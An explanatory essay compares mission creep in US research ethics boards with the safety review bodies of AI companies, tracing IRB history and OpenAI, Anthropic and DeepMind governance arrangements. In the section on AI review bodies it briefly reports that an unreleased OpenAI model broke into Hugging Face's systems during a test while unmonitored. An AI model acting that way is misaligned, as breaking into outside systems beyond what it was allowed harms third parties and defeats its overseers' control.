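# Mission creep in AI safety review bodies and lessons from research ethics boards

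## What research ethics boards and AI safety review bodies do

An institutional review board (IRB) is a US committee that must approve covered research on people before it starts. Most other countries have similar bodies, called research ethics committees or research ethics boards. Governments set up these boards because doctors had harmed people in medical experiments. Over the following decades, the boards also began reviewing interviews, surveys and oral history, and critics say this used up effort needed to review dangerous experiments.

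Companies that build advanced AI now have safety review bodies, which review whether the company may train a model further, use it internally or release it, and on what conditions. Like IRBs, these bodies exist mainly to prevent rare and terrible events but can fill their time with other things. The question is whether they can lose sight of disasters by reviewing too much else. IRBs have about fifty years of history that bears on the answer. AI safety review bodies have existed for only a few years, and the evidence about them is much more limited.

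### Institutional review boards

The best-known abuse behind the American system is the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, and about 200 who did not, to see how the disease progressed. The doctors told the men they were treating them for "bad blood" and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. In 1963, doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into elderly patients without telling them what the injections contained. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis.

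The press exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, and Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. The act made a review board a condition of federal health funding for research on people and created a national commission to work out the ethical principles behind the reviews. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 rests on respect for persons (in practice, informed consent), beneficence (weighing risks against benefits) and justice (who bears the burdens of research and who benefits). The Common Rule, a federal regulation issued in 1991, put these principles into practice by setting out which research on people needs review and by what criteria. A revised version took effect in 2018.

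A board needs at least five members. One must be a scientist, one must come from outside the sciences, and one must have no other tie to the institution. A member with a stake in a study cannot take part in the decision on it.

*Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, a report by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) from around 2000, describes the boards' powers. A board can approve a study, demand changes, refuse it, or suspend it once it is under way. Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the knowledge the study may yield, that the choice of subjects is fair, and that the researchers will seek informed consent. The AAUP cites a study for the National Institutes of Health which found that boards rejected few proposals but approved fewer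 than 20 percent as submitted, so boards mostly use their power to make researchers change their plans. The power to refuse still matters because university officials cannot overturn a refusal, though they may block a study the board has approved.

How hard a board looks is supposed to depend on the risk, and the Common Rule has three levels:

- **Exempt.** Research in a listed low-risk category escapes most of the rule's requirements. The 1991 rule had six categories, which took in most surveys and interviews, studies of teaching methods and even taste tests of food. The current rule has eight. "Exempt" is a slightly misleading word, since a board can ask for paperwork to confirm that a project qualifies and, as the AAUP observed, usually does.
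- **Expedited.** The chair or another experienced member reads the proposal without a meeting. This route is open to research that fits a published list of procedures and carries only minimal risk, meaning that it is no more hazardous than daily life or a routine examination. An expedited reviewer cannot refuse a study. Only the full board can.
- **Full board.** Everything else goes to a meeting with a majority of members present, at least one of them a nonscientist, and needs the votes of most of those in the room.

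According to the AAUP, about 4,000 research ethics boards were operating in the United States as of 2000. In 1995, between 35,000 and 45,000 investigators worked under such boards. About three quarters of the research the boards reviewed was clinical or biomedical.

### Review bodies at AI companies

AI companies have nothing so uniform. Each designs its own arrangement, and the committees differ a good deal in what they can actually stop.

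OpenAI's main reviewing committee is the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI created it in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for testing its most capable models and for the safeguards they need. Under the current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group reads the test results for each covered model and judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The group then recommends what to do, but it has no veto. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", and leadership can decide without its participation.

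The Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand reports, while the board can reverse a decision. The committee has become more independent since its founding. When OpenAI (2024) announced it, chief executive Sam Altman was one of its leaders, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. It now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter chairs it, and Paul Christiano, who has evaluated AI models for the US government, joined in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which cleared the way for its restructuring, give the committee authority to require further safeguards and to halt a release.

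These arrangements may change soon. In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which supports the framework, in July, but the company says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The two committees were evidently still in place that autumn, when Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to both committees and a Mission Advisory Council as the bodies with oversight responsibility for safety. In November the company added independent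 assessments by four organizations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, which will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on two executives rather than a committee like OpenAI's. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. They share the decision with the board before going ahead, and also with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust's power is mainly indirect, through its ability to elect a majority of the board.

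Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles and recommends whether to continue developing or deploying a model. Its AGI Safety Council works on extreme risks from more powerful future systems. Under the company's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as these approve the response plan when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. Microsoft's Aether committee advises the company's leaders on AI, and its Office of Responsible AI reviews sensitive uses. For its most capable models, Microsoft's 2025 frontier framework leaves the decision to executives or their delegates.

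Some ordinary firms have a more modest body, the algorithm review board, which reviews software that a bank or hospital, for example, wants to use. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight of whom described such a board. Three of the eight boards had no decision-making power. The others decided by vote or consensus, or left decisions to their co-chairs. In finance and part of the health sector, boards reviewed every algorithm, though some examined the riskier ones more closely. Interviewees described the tension with profit as the greatest difficulty. None thought an IRB was sufficient for this kind of governance, in part because IRBs cover only research. The researchers chose people who were likely to take part in such governance,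 so their sample doesn't show how common the boards are.

### Mission creep and justified growth

The Illinois White Paper, which C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues at the University of Illinois published in 2005, made "mission creep" the standard name for what had happened to IRBs. Mission creep means that the boards review more kinds of cases, their workload grows, and their criteria become vaguer.

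A board can loosen its idea of what counts as harm without taking on any new kind of case. It might, for example, start asking whether a study would embarrass the university. The AAUP worried about something similar, a board that tried to ban research it found offensive, such as work on abortion or on race and intelligence. A larger caseload alone isn't mission creep, as when a hospital doubles its drug trials and gives its board twice the work.

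So growth alone is weak evidence of mission creep, which is growth beyond what the body's purpose requires. A fair test is whether the new cases could plausibly lead to the harm that the body exists to prevent. After a patient died in a gene-transfer study at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, people called for stronger protections. Closer review of gene-transfer trials was squarely within the purpose of IRBs. Reviewing a historian's interview with a retired senator is harder to justify by this test.

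Something similar to the gene-transfer case happened at OpenAI in 2026. Under its framework, most models needed safeguards before outside release, and only models at the highest threshold, "Critical", needed full safeguards during development. After the Hugging Face break-in, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company argued that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier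 reinforcement learning run continued.

Reviewing training and internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company that built it) follows from the purpose of AI safety review bodies. A model that breaks into another company's systems before its release is a clear example of the danger these bodies exist to catch. Such reviews do add more kinds of cases and more work, which are two of the three elements in the Illinois definition of mission creep.

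Other cases are harder to judge, partly because the bodies' purpose is not fixed. They mainly exist to prevent catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or vast economic damage, but the threshold varies between documents. The Preparedness Framework sets it at thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. Whether this is mission creep depends on whether AI-driven influence campaigns can do catastrophic harm, and reasonable people disagree about that.

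### Where the comparison holds

IRBs and AI review bodies both depend on the attention of a few experts, and both have a say in what they review. An IRB, not the researcher, judges whether a project falls under the Common Rule, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles doubts about whether the company's framework covers a model. They are less alike in other respects.

| | IRB | AI safety review body | Does the comparison hold? |
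|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Federal rules require a board for covered research | Californian and EU rules require companies to manage and document severe risks, but largely leave the committee's design to them | Weakly |
| Power | Binding: officials cannot approve what the board refuses | Mostly advisory: executives decide, though OpenAI's board committee can halt a release | Only at the top |
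| Number of cases | Tens of thousands of investigators under thousands of boards | Few models at a leading AI company; sometimes every algorithm at a bank or hospital | Well for algorithm review boards, poorly for leading AI companies |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the research subjects, who can refuse to take part | Mostly outsiders, who have no such choice | Weakly |
| Commercial pressure on the reviewer | Moderate: institutions want grants, and some boards live on fees from sponsors | Strong: the company that profits from a release usually employs or appoints the reviewers | In part |

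Mission creep would look different in an AI safety committee than in a university ethics board because the committee reviews fewer cases. A university board can be overwhelmed by the number of proposals, while a committee that sees a modest number of models a year is more likely to be overwhelmed by questions about each one, as every new kind of harm adds a test, a report and an argument. The length of the queue would not show this growth.

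IRBs rely heavily on informed consent in medical research, because a volunteer who understands the risks can decline or withdraw. Nobody can get consent from everyone whom a cyberattack or an engineered disease might harm, so an AI review body has to rely almost entirely on its own judgment of the risk.

Commercial pressure is probably the most serious difference between AI review bodies and IRBs. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's governance, notes that all but two of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company they are supposed to keep in check. OpenAI has not always given in to this pressure. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. Still, an AI company that delays a model loses revenue and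 ground to its rivals, while a university loses little when its board delays a survey. A university can also lose its federal funding if the board misses a violation, so it has reason to review too much. This difference should make AI review bodies slower than IRBs to take on extra cases. It also leaves them less time and goodwill to waste on trivial ones.

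## How human-subjects review spread to interviews, surveys and oral history

Federal review of research on people began with medical grants. Between 1966 and 1995, federal health officials extended it step by step to interviews, surveys and observation, and many universities went further than the officials required. In *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, the historian Schrag (2009) traced these steps through memos in the National Archives. Schrag is a firm critic of review in the humanities, but his account quotes the officials who wanted wider review as well as those who fought it.

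### From medical grants to "behavioral" research

In February 1966 the US Surgeon General, William Stewart, announced that the Public Health Service would fund research only after a researcher's colleagues had reviewed the plans for protecting subjects. Reviewers had to judge, among other things, the "potential medical benefits" of a study, so Stewart clearly had medicine in mind. Dael Wolfle, who had helped write the recommendation behind the policy, later said that its authors had never meant it to cover surveys or questionnaires.

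But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the research arm of the Public Health Service, also paid for some psychology, sociology and anthropology. Its director, James Shannon, thought that a behavioral scientist asking an insecure person about sex could cause more trouble than a doctor with a needle. In 1965, Representative Cornelius Gallagher had held congressional hearings on a related worry, invasions of privacy, including the personality tests that federal agencies gave to employees and job applicants.

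The NIH asked social scientists for their views and mostly heard objections. The American Sociological Association warned that a local committee might be incompetent or biased. The anthropologist Margaret Mead replied that her field had informants, not subjects. In December 1966 the Public Health Service nevertheless extended the policy to all research on people, explicitly including the behavioral and social sciences. It promised thorough scrutiny only for the riskiest projects. In 1971 its parent agency, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, applied the requirement to all the research it sponsored.

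The Tuskegee scandal then brought in Congress. Senators spent their 1973 hearings almost entirely on medicine. The only other research they investigated was behavior modification, the use of rewards and punishments to change how people act, which worried them most in prisons and mental hospitals. Their bill nevertheless covered "behavioral research" in general, and the National Research Act of 1974 kept the word "behavioral". The act does not mention social research, but the department's own regulations covered any research on people that the department funded. The department had rushed those regulations out weeks before the act so that Congress would not give the job to a new agency. Ronald Lamont-Havers, who had led the department's study group on the subject, noticed the mismatch and called the references to social science in a draft manual an error, but the department did not change the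 regulations.

In 1974 Donald Chalkley, an NIH official, complained that one of the bills in Congress would put low-risk research through a system built for dangerous experiments, and so "unnecessarily dilute the attention given to potentially serious issues in clinical investigation". Critics of mission creep made the same charge three decades later.

The national commission that wrote the Belmont Report widened the scope of review again. It defined research as a formal investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", a phrase it chose to separate research from ordinary medical treatment. It defined a human subject as anyone from whom a researcher obtains data through interaction, or about whom the researcher obtains identifiable private information. Together, these definitions covered nearly every scholar who asks living people questions. The commission's own staff sociologist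 admitted that the commission was proposing to cover educational research without having examined it in any detail.

### The exemptions of 1981 and their erosion

The department's lawyers tried to narrow the rules in 1979. Peter Hamilton, the deputy general counsel, argued that most surveys were harmless and that reading them all would distract boards from riskier research. The health agencies replied, without giving any examples, that leaked answers about mental illness or childhood behavior could stigmatize a person for life.

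Outside the government, the leading critics were Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, and Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's review board. Pattullo proposed that research on competent adults should need no prior review unless it involved deceit, intrusion on the person, or withholding something people needed or were used to having. Twelve scholarly and education associations endorsed the proposal.

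The critics got a list of exemptions instead, but a generous one. Under the regulations of January 1981, an interview or survey needed review only if three things were all true:

- the records identified the person;
- the answers could expose the person to legal trouble or damage their finances or job prospects;
- the questions dealt with sensitive behavior, such as drug use or sex.

Interviews with public officials were always exempt, and the rules applied only to research the department funded. Charles McCarthy, who ran the department's research-protection office, claimed the change would deregulate about 80 percent of research, but Schrag found no basis for that figure. Most social scientists were satisfied anyway, and the American Sociological Association told its members to "take heart".

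The limit based on funding source was the first to weaken. Within three months, McCarthy announced that his office would distribute model agreements encouraging universities to apply federal standards to all their research, whoever paid for it. By 1985, Pattullo estimated that most universities had signed. The AAUP later reported that about three quarters of the largest research institutions had extended review to all research on people.

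Pool died in 1984, and no one took his place. The exemption itself shrank in 1991, when the Common Rule gave federal agencies a shared text. McCarthy chaired the committee that drafted it, which held no public hearings. By Schrag's count, the committee deleted 28 words from the exemption and added two. It dropped the condition about sensitive behavior without explaining why, and it added damage to a person's "reputation" to the list of harms. An interview now needed review if it identified the person and the answers could damage their reputation, which is the case for many interviews in political science.

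### Who decides that a study is exempt

The lawyers who drafted the exemptions in 1979 expected researchers to decide for themselves whether their work was exempt. They had considered the risk of abuse, but thought that checking every claim might be little different from the review the exemptions were supposed to remove. The published regulations did not include this explanation.

In the early 1980s, some board chairs began telling researchers to submit proposals just to establish that their work was exempt. Richard Louttit of the National Science Foundation, who had helped draft the 1981 rules, called this "contradictory". As late as 1988, the health department accepted any arrangement a university chose, including letting researchers decide for themselves whether their work was exempt. In 1995, its research-protection office advised boards across the country that investigators "should not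 have the authority" to make that decision on their own. The office's staff believed that some institutions were misreading the exemptions, but they presented no evidence that this was common.

After that, claiming an exemption could take almost as much paperwork as a review. The AAUP found that the University of Nevada, Reno asked researchers claiming an exemption to submit their consent form, questionnaire and letters of permission from research sites. In a 1998 evaluation for the NIH, board chairs reported that they exempted only about a third of the projects that qualified.

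### The federal suspensions

Between 1998 and 2001, federal regulators suspended research at several major institutions. In May 1999 they suspended it at Duke University's medical center for several days because of problems with how its review board worked and kept records, not because a patient had been hurt. In July 2001 they suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an asthma experiment.

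The case closest to social science was at Virginia Commonwealth University, where regulators halted research in January 2000 after a man complained that researchers had made him a subject without his consent. He had read a survey they mailed to his adult daughter, a twin, and found that it asked her about his medical history.

These suspensions meant that a paperwork lapse in one study could stop hundreds of others at the same university. Their timing helps explain why so many complaints about the boards date from these years. Scholars who had trained in the quiet 1980s now found that boards claimed authority over oral history, journalism and folklore. In 1998 three historians' organizations persuaded the government to list oral history among the methods eligible for expedited review. It was an awkward victory, because boards have the authority to review any method on that list.

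### What boards did with interviews and surveys

The best-documented early dispute took place at MIT in 1975. The university's review board told a political scientist that he could not interview activists in Boston who were breaking the law in their campaign against school busing, because prosecutors might use the interviews against them. That danger was real, but leaving a major political conflict unstudied was also a harm. The decision also led Pool, the political scientist's colleague, to join the fight against the regulations.

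A dispute over journalism teaching at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill ended more happily. Journalism professors and students feared that review of their reporting would violate freedom of the press. They and the board agreed, in guidelines issued in 2000, that most news stories do not contribute to generalizable knowledge and so need no review, though stories that rely on opinion polls or field experiments still do.

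Oral historians described a more basic misunderstanding. In April 2000 Linda Shopes, a historian at the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission, told a federal bioethics commission that boards had required some of her colleagues to submit detailed questionnaires before an interview, hide the speaker's identity, or destroy the tapes afterwards. Anonymity makes sense in a drug trial, but an oral history without names or tapes is close to worthless. Shopes was passing on colleagues' reports and did not say how many boards had made such demands.

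Boards also disagreed about signed consent, although they applied the same federal rule. The University of Michigan's board often waived written consent for surveys and treated a returned questionnaire as agreement. Stanford told researchers to get signatures unless they had "compelling reasons" not to. Boards have had this discretion for decades. A board may waive consent altogether if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the study would be impracticable without it (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

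Other stories are anecdotes, with no university or date attached:

- **The healers.** A board told a scholar to get signed consent forms from *curanderos*, folk healers in Hispanic communities. Many were illiterate, and some were in the country illegally or at risk of prosecution for practicing medicine without a license, so a signature would have created the very danger it was supposed to guard against. After months of negotiation, the university accepted a recorded blessing in place of a signature. By then, much of the money for transcription and translation had gone. The AAUP took the story from another scholar's account.
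- **The PhD student.** A board told a white student who was studying career expectations and ethnicity not to interview Black PhD students, because the interviews might traumatize them. The AAUP repeated this story in 2006, and it has become one of the most quoted in the debate. If it is accurate, the board treated adults who were training to be researchers as unable to decide whether to answer a few questions.

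Nobody knows how typical such cases are. In spring 2000, scholarly associations informally surveyed their members and heard from about 200 professors. Some reported long delays and ignorant reviewers, while others praised their boards for raising ethical issues and improving their proposals. People with a grievance are more likely to answer that kind of survey, so it shows that the problems existed but not how often they occurred.

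### The organized response

The AAUP's first response was moderate. In a report from around 2000, it rejected the argument that prior review in itself violates academic freedom, because scholars have a duty not to harm people, whoever pays for the work. It recommended at least three social scientists on boards at mid-sized universities, a way to appeal decisions, and possibly blanket exemptions for surveys or oral history. By 2006, Schrag notes, an AAUP subcommittee went further and proposed exempting all surveys, interviews and public observation of autonomous adults, without requiring a board to approve the exemption.

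The Illinois White Paper grew out of a 2003 University of Illinois conference on applying human-subjects rules outside medicine. It recommended that boards concentrate on the most dangerous research and reduce or drop their review of many low-risk fields in the social sciences and humanities. Unlike the AAUP, it made the safety of medical subjects a main part of its argument, so it could appeal to people who cared little about historians' freedom.

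Schrag expanded his history into a book, *Ethical Imperialism*, in 2010. In an interview with Washington Monthly, he argued that the boards had become obsolete and ineffective and were scaring social scientists away from hard-hitting research. AAUP's *Regulated Research*, a review of the book by an anthropologist who sat on one of these boards, describes a process that colleagues dread and often deride.

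Canada had a similar argument without the American history. In 1998 its three federal research councils adopted a single ethics policy for every discipline. Kevin Haggerty, a sociologist at the University of Alberta who had served on a research ethics board, described the result in 2004 as "ethics creep", meaning that the system was reaching new people and activities and regulating more intensely what it already covered. The councils' revised policy of 2010 added a chapter on qualitative research but kept one standard for all fields. The Canadian case suggests that accidents of wording in the American rules, such as the word "behavioral", cannot fully explain the spread of ethics review.

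### The case for reviewing social research

Some social scientists have put people at serious risk. In the 1960s the sociologist Laud Humphreys acted as a lookout for men having sex in public restrooms, wrote down their license plate numbers and traced their addresses. About a year later he visited them at home in disguise, pretending to conduct a health survey. If exposed, the men could have lost their jobs, their marriages or their freedom. In 1954 University of Chicago researchers secretly recorded jury deliberations in Kansas, and Congress soon made the practice a crime.

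Both studies relied on deception, which Pattullo's rule would have kept under review. Boston College's Belfast Project is a harder case for the critics. From 2001 its interviewers recorded former paramilitaries from the Northern Ireland conflict and promised to keep the tapes secret until the speakers died. The British authorities later obtained some of the tapes through American courts, and police used them in a murder investigation. The former paramilitaries had agreed to talk, and the interviewers had not hidden the purpose. The project was ordinary oral history, and its danger was the one MIT's board had identified in 1975. A good reviewer might have spotted that the college could not keep its promise, though forbidding the interviews would have been a poor remedy.

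Harm on this scale seems to be rare. The national commission's survey in the 1970s found harmful effects in four of 729 behavioral projects. Across all 2,039 projects, including medical ones, three reported a breach of confidentiality that had harmed or embarrassed someone. McCarthy argued that there were few documented abuses because review was working. That is possible, but he had no evidence. Schrag notes that no one justified the 1991 restrictions by pointing to a wave of abuses under the looser rules of 1981. Some problems may have gone unnoticed, though, because problems in social research have generally drawn less media attention than those in medicine, according to a National Academies history.

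The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the president, defended wide review on principle. In December 2000 it proposed that one definition of research on people should apply in every field, including the humanities, business and law. The proposal's appeal is fairness, because leaked secrets can hurt a person just as much whatever the researcher's field. But fields can share a definition without sharing a review procedure. The Belfast interviews were dangerous enough to deserve careful review, but most interviews are not. Because officials extended review to whole methods, boards received both the dangerous interviews and the ordinary ones.

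### The revised Common Rule and current proposals

In the 2000s federal officials suggested that most oral history needed no review because it did not produce generalizable knowledge. The national commission had not meant the phrase that way, and many boards kept reviewing oral history.

A broader revision of the Common Rule began in 2011. Its 2015 draft pleased many critics, and Social Science Space (2015) welcomed it as a big step forward. The draft would have let researchers determine whether their own studies were exempt by answering questions in an online tool. The agencies dropped that idea from the final version, published in January 2017. Social Science Space's *Common Rule Reform* (2017) called the result "a botched job".

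Even so, the final rule gave historians and journalists most of what they wanted. It excludes oral history, journalism, biography, literary criticism, legal research and historical scholarship from its definition of research, provided they focus directly on the specific individuals they describe. A historian recording a retired senator's memories therefore doesn't need board review. Interviewing forty nurses to draw conclusions about nursing still counts as research under the rule, although a sociologist's study of this kind will usually be exempt.

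The revision also widened the exemptions, adding one for harmless behavioral experiments with adults who agree to take part. It ended yearly re-review for many low-risk studies, according to Kusterbeck. The government stopped inviting universities to extend their federal agreements to research without federal funding, though they can still do so as their own policy. The rule does not specify who decides whether a study is exempt, and federal officials still recommend that researchers not make that decision themselves.

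The changes have not worked as smoothly as the agencies hoped. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) reports that boards apply the new exemptions inconsistently. The revision also introduced "limited IRB review", a partial check on some exempt studies, which added forms and procedures. The report offers 53 options for cutting the burden of research regulation, 16 of them on research with people. These 16 deal mainly with conflicts between agencies' rules, trials that run at several sites, and faster review in emergencies, and none is specifically about social science. The report also includes a more general principle that oversight should match the level of risk, which would help social scientists if agencies and universities followed it. But few earlier recommendations of this kind have been adopted, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Simplify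 Research Regulations* acknowledges.

Reform in 2026 has also centered on medicine. In June the Department of Health and Human Services announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up clinical trials. According to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026), the plan includes discussions on IRB reform and work on a rule that would require a single board for multi-site studies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. The plan is mostly proposals, draft guidance and voluntary pilots.

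The department is also planning to loosen the Common Rule. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) quotes the department's argument that the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". Two pseudonymous critics, butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid (2026), write in *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* that the proposal would let more research bypass the boards and would lower the standards for informed consent. They fear for prisoners, nursing-home residents and others whom researchers could easily pressure. A single deregulatory rule could both exempt more interviews and weaken consent rules for medical experiments, although the first change does not require the second.

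## Why review boards take on more than they were set up to do

Before the federal crackdown of the late 1990s, two full-time professionals ran Northwestern University's ethics review office. By 2007 the office had a staff of 26, and the university had gone from one review panel to six. The Common Rule had barely changed over that period. Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues (2007) tell this history in *Regulating Creativity*, partly from memory, as most of the ten authors worked at Northwestern and several had served on its boards or in the review office.

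In *Regulating Human Research* (2020), the sociologist Babb, who interviewed more than fifty people in and around the boards, reports that much the same happened at large research universities and medical centers across the country. Social scientists came under closer review because their universities began reading the existing rules more strictly. No new rule required this, so any explanation of the closer review has to cover why universities changed their reading.

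### Unequal blame

A board member has much more to fear from wrongly approving a study than from wrongly obstructing one. Carl Schneider, a law professor and severe critic of the boards, explained why in an interview with Inside Higher Ed. Researchers can't risk alienating a board, so the board rarely suffers for saying no. But if it approves a study that causes trouble, such as embarrassment for the university, lawsuits or federal sanctions, it may take the blame.

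This can distort a reviewer's decisions. Suppose a study has probability p of doing harm, and the changes a reviewer could demand would prevent that harm. A reviewer who cares only about personal consequences demands the changes when p × B is greater than c, where B is the blame the reviewer would bear and c is the burden of delay on the reviewer. Society should want the changes only when p × L is greater than C, where L is the whole harm and C is the total burden of delay on everyone.

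Here is an illustration with invented numbers, for a survey that asks nurses about burnout:

| | Reviewer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss if the harm happens | B = $200,000 (damage to a career) | L = $500,000 (harm to the nurses) |
| Cost of demanding changes | c = $50 (an hour's work) | C = $3,000 (lost research time and later results) |
| Expected loss avoided | $200 | $500 |
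| Are the changes worthwhile? | Yes | No |

The reviewer demands the changes, although they do society six times as much harm as good. The reviewer has a smaller stake in the harm than the nurses do, but bears only a sixtieth of the burden of delay. On these numbers, the reviewer demands changes whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 4,000, although they are worth making for society only when it is above about 1 in 167.

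The same formula can also predict too little caution. B is limited because a reviewer can lose a career only once, but L has no limit. Suppose an experiment could do $10 billion of harm, and delaying it to make changes would cost society $1 million. The changes are worth the delay to society whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 10,000, but the reviewer still asks for them only above 1 in 4,000, so the same reviewer who was too strict with the nurses' survey is too lax with this experiment.

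Real reviewers also care about research and the people in it. *Victims in Our Own Minds* (Stark 2007) describes a board that let a researcher stretch the letter of the rules to recruit the subjects she needed. The chair accepted that the board might have to apologize to the government "and get our hand slapped". Stark deliberately picked boards that worked better than most. But in a collection of readers' comments published by the blogger Scott Alexander, a medical researcher who submits a project to a board every month or so also reported that no board had ever refused a study or asked for more than trivial changes. Unequal blame pushes boards toward caution, but some clearly resist it.

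### The threat of losing all research

The federal suspensions of 1998 to 2001 made the penalty for a mistake far larger, since one error could now halt every federally funded study at a university. One of the suspended institutions, the University of Illinois at Chicago, was in the same city as Northwestern's review office.

Administrators also couldn't tell how serious a mistake had to be before the whole university was held at fault. Bledsoe and colleagues describe two ways to view a researcher's violation, either as a problem the university can contain by correcting the researcher and carrying on, or as a failure of the whole institution. Federal officials had never settled the question, but when they cut off funding, they treated the whole institution as at fault. Even an extra interview subject or an unapproved follow-up question seemed dangerous, and universities began to treat optional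 federal guidance as binding.

The timing supports this explanation. Northwestern created four new panels at once in September 2000, in the middle of the suspensions. Bledsoe and colleagues knew of no reports that social research had become more harmful, so new dangers can't easily explain the change.

If boards took on more only because they feared suspension, they should have relaxed as that threat faded, which it did. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the federal rules, opened 258 investigations in response to complaints or other signs of trouble in the 44 months to June 2002. It opened 131 in the next five years, according to Weil, Rooney and colleagues (2010), in *OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters*. The trade newsletter RRC reported that new cases fell to six in 2009. In 2017, Carome complained in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the consumer group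 Public Citizen, that enforcement had plummeted. OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* show 17 active cases in early fiscal 2019 and three in the first quarter of fiscal 2026.

Universities relaxed only in part. More than 90 percent of a group of institutions had once promised to apply the federal rules to all their research, whoever funded it. By the time Weil and colleagues wrote, about 74 percent still made that promise. That figure comes from an informal check, and a university that withdraws the promise can still review everything. Meanwhile, institutions sent OHRP 918 reports of problems in fiscal 2019 and 967 in fiscal 2025, although the number of active cases had fallen sharply. Institutions have a legal duty to report, and OHRP also considers, among other factors, whether they have reported relatively little when it chooses which ones to inspect without a complaint.

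### What inspectors reward

When Babb visited OHRP, it had 22 employees to oversee more than 10,000 boards. It also has no power to set ethical precedents. Its inspectors therefore mostly check whether a board followed the required steps and can prove it.

The Illinois White Paper reports that 28 percent of the faults federal inspectors cited concerned missing or poor written procedures, 21 percent concerned minutes, and 13 percent concerned the quorum, the number of members who must be present. Another 11 percent concerned missing elements of informed consent. Only 12 percent concerned poor review of the research itself.

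In a 1975 essay, the management scholar Steven Kerr described the general problem as the folly of rewarding one behavior while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote professors for their publications, so professors neglect their students. Similarly, if a government hopes for careful ethical judgment but penalizes boards for poor minutes, the boards will focus on their minutes instead. The sociologist Robert Merton called the result goal displacement, meaning that the rules an organization adopted to reach its goal become the goal.

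One of Alexander's readers, who monitored a clinical trial, wrote that a doctor running one site had ignored patients' liver tests for months while the patients kept taking an experimental drug. The site reported this to its ethics board, which acknowledged receipt and did nothing more. The story is anonymous, but it is what Kerr's argument would lead us to expect, since the board had received the required report.

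Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend some of the arrangements that Kerr mocked. They argue that organizations often have to serve two conflicting goals, and that an apparently inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to manage the conflict. OHRP could use this defense, because the government wants local experts to make the ethical judgments and also wants proof that they made them, which only records can give. The defense is reasonable as long as good records usually accompany good judgment.

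The White Paper's figures also look exaggerated beside the official count. Weil and colleagues, most of them federal oversight staff, reviewed 235 letters that OHRP sent between August 2002 and August 2007, which contained 762 citations. Of these, 34 percent concerned informed consent, 20 percent the initial review of studies, 15 percent written procedures, and only 4 percent board records, including minutes. Almost two thirds of the citations about initial review were for approving studies without properly making the judgments the rules require, such as whether the risks were reasonable. Consent and initial review were also the most common categories in the staff's previous count, which covered 1998 to 2002, so a change over time probably doesn't explain the difference from the White Paper.

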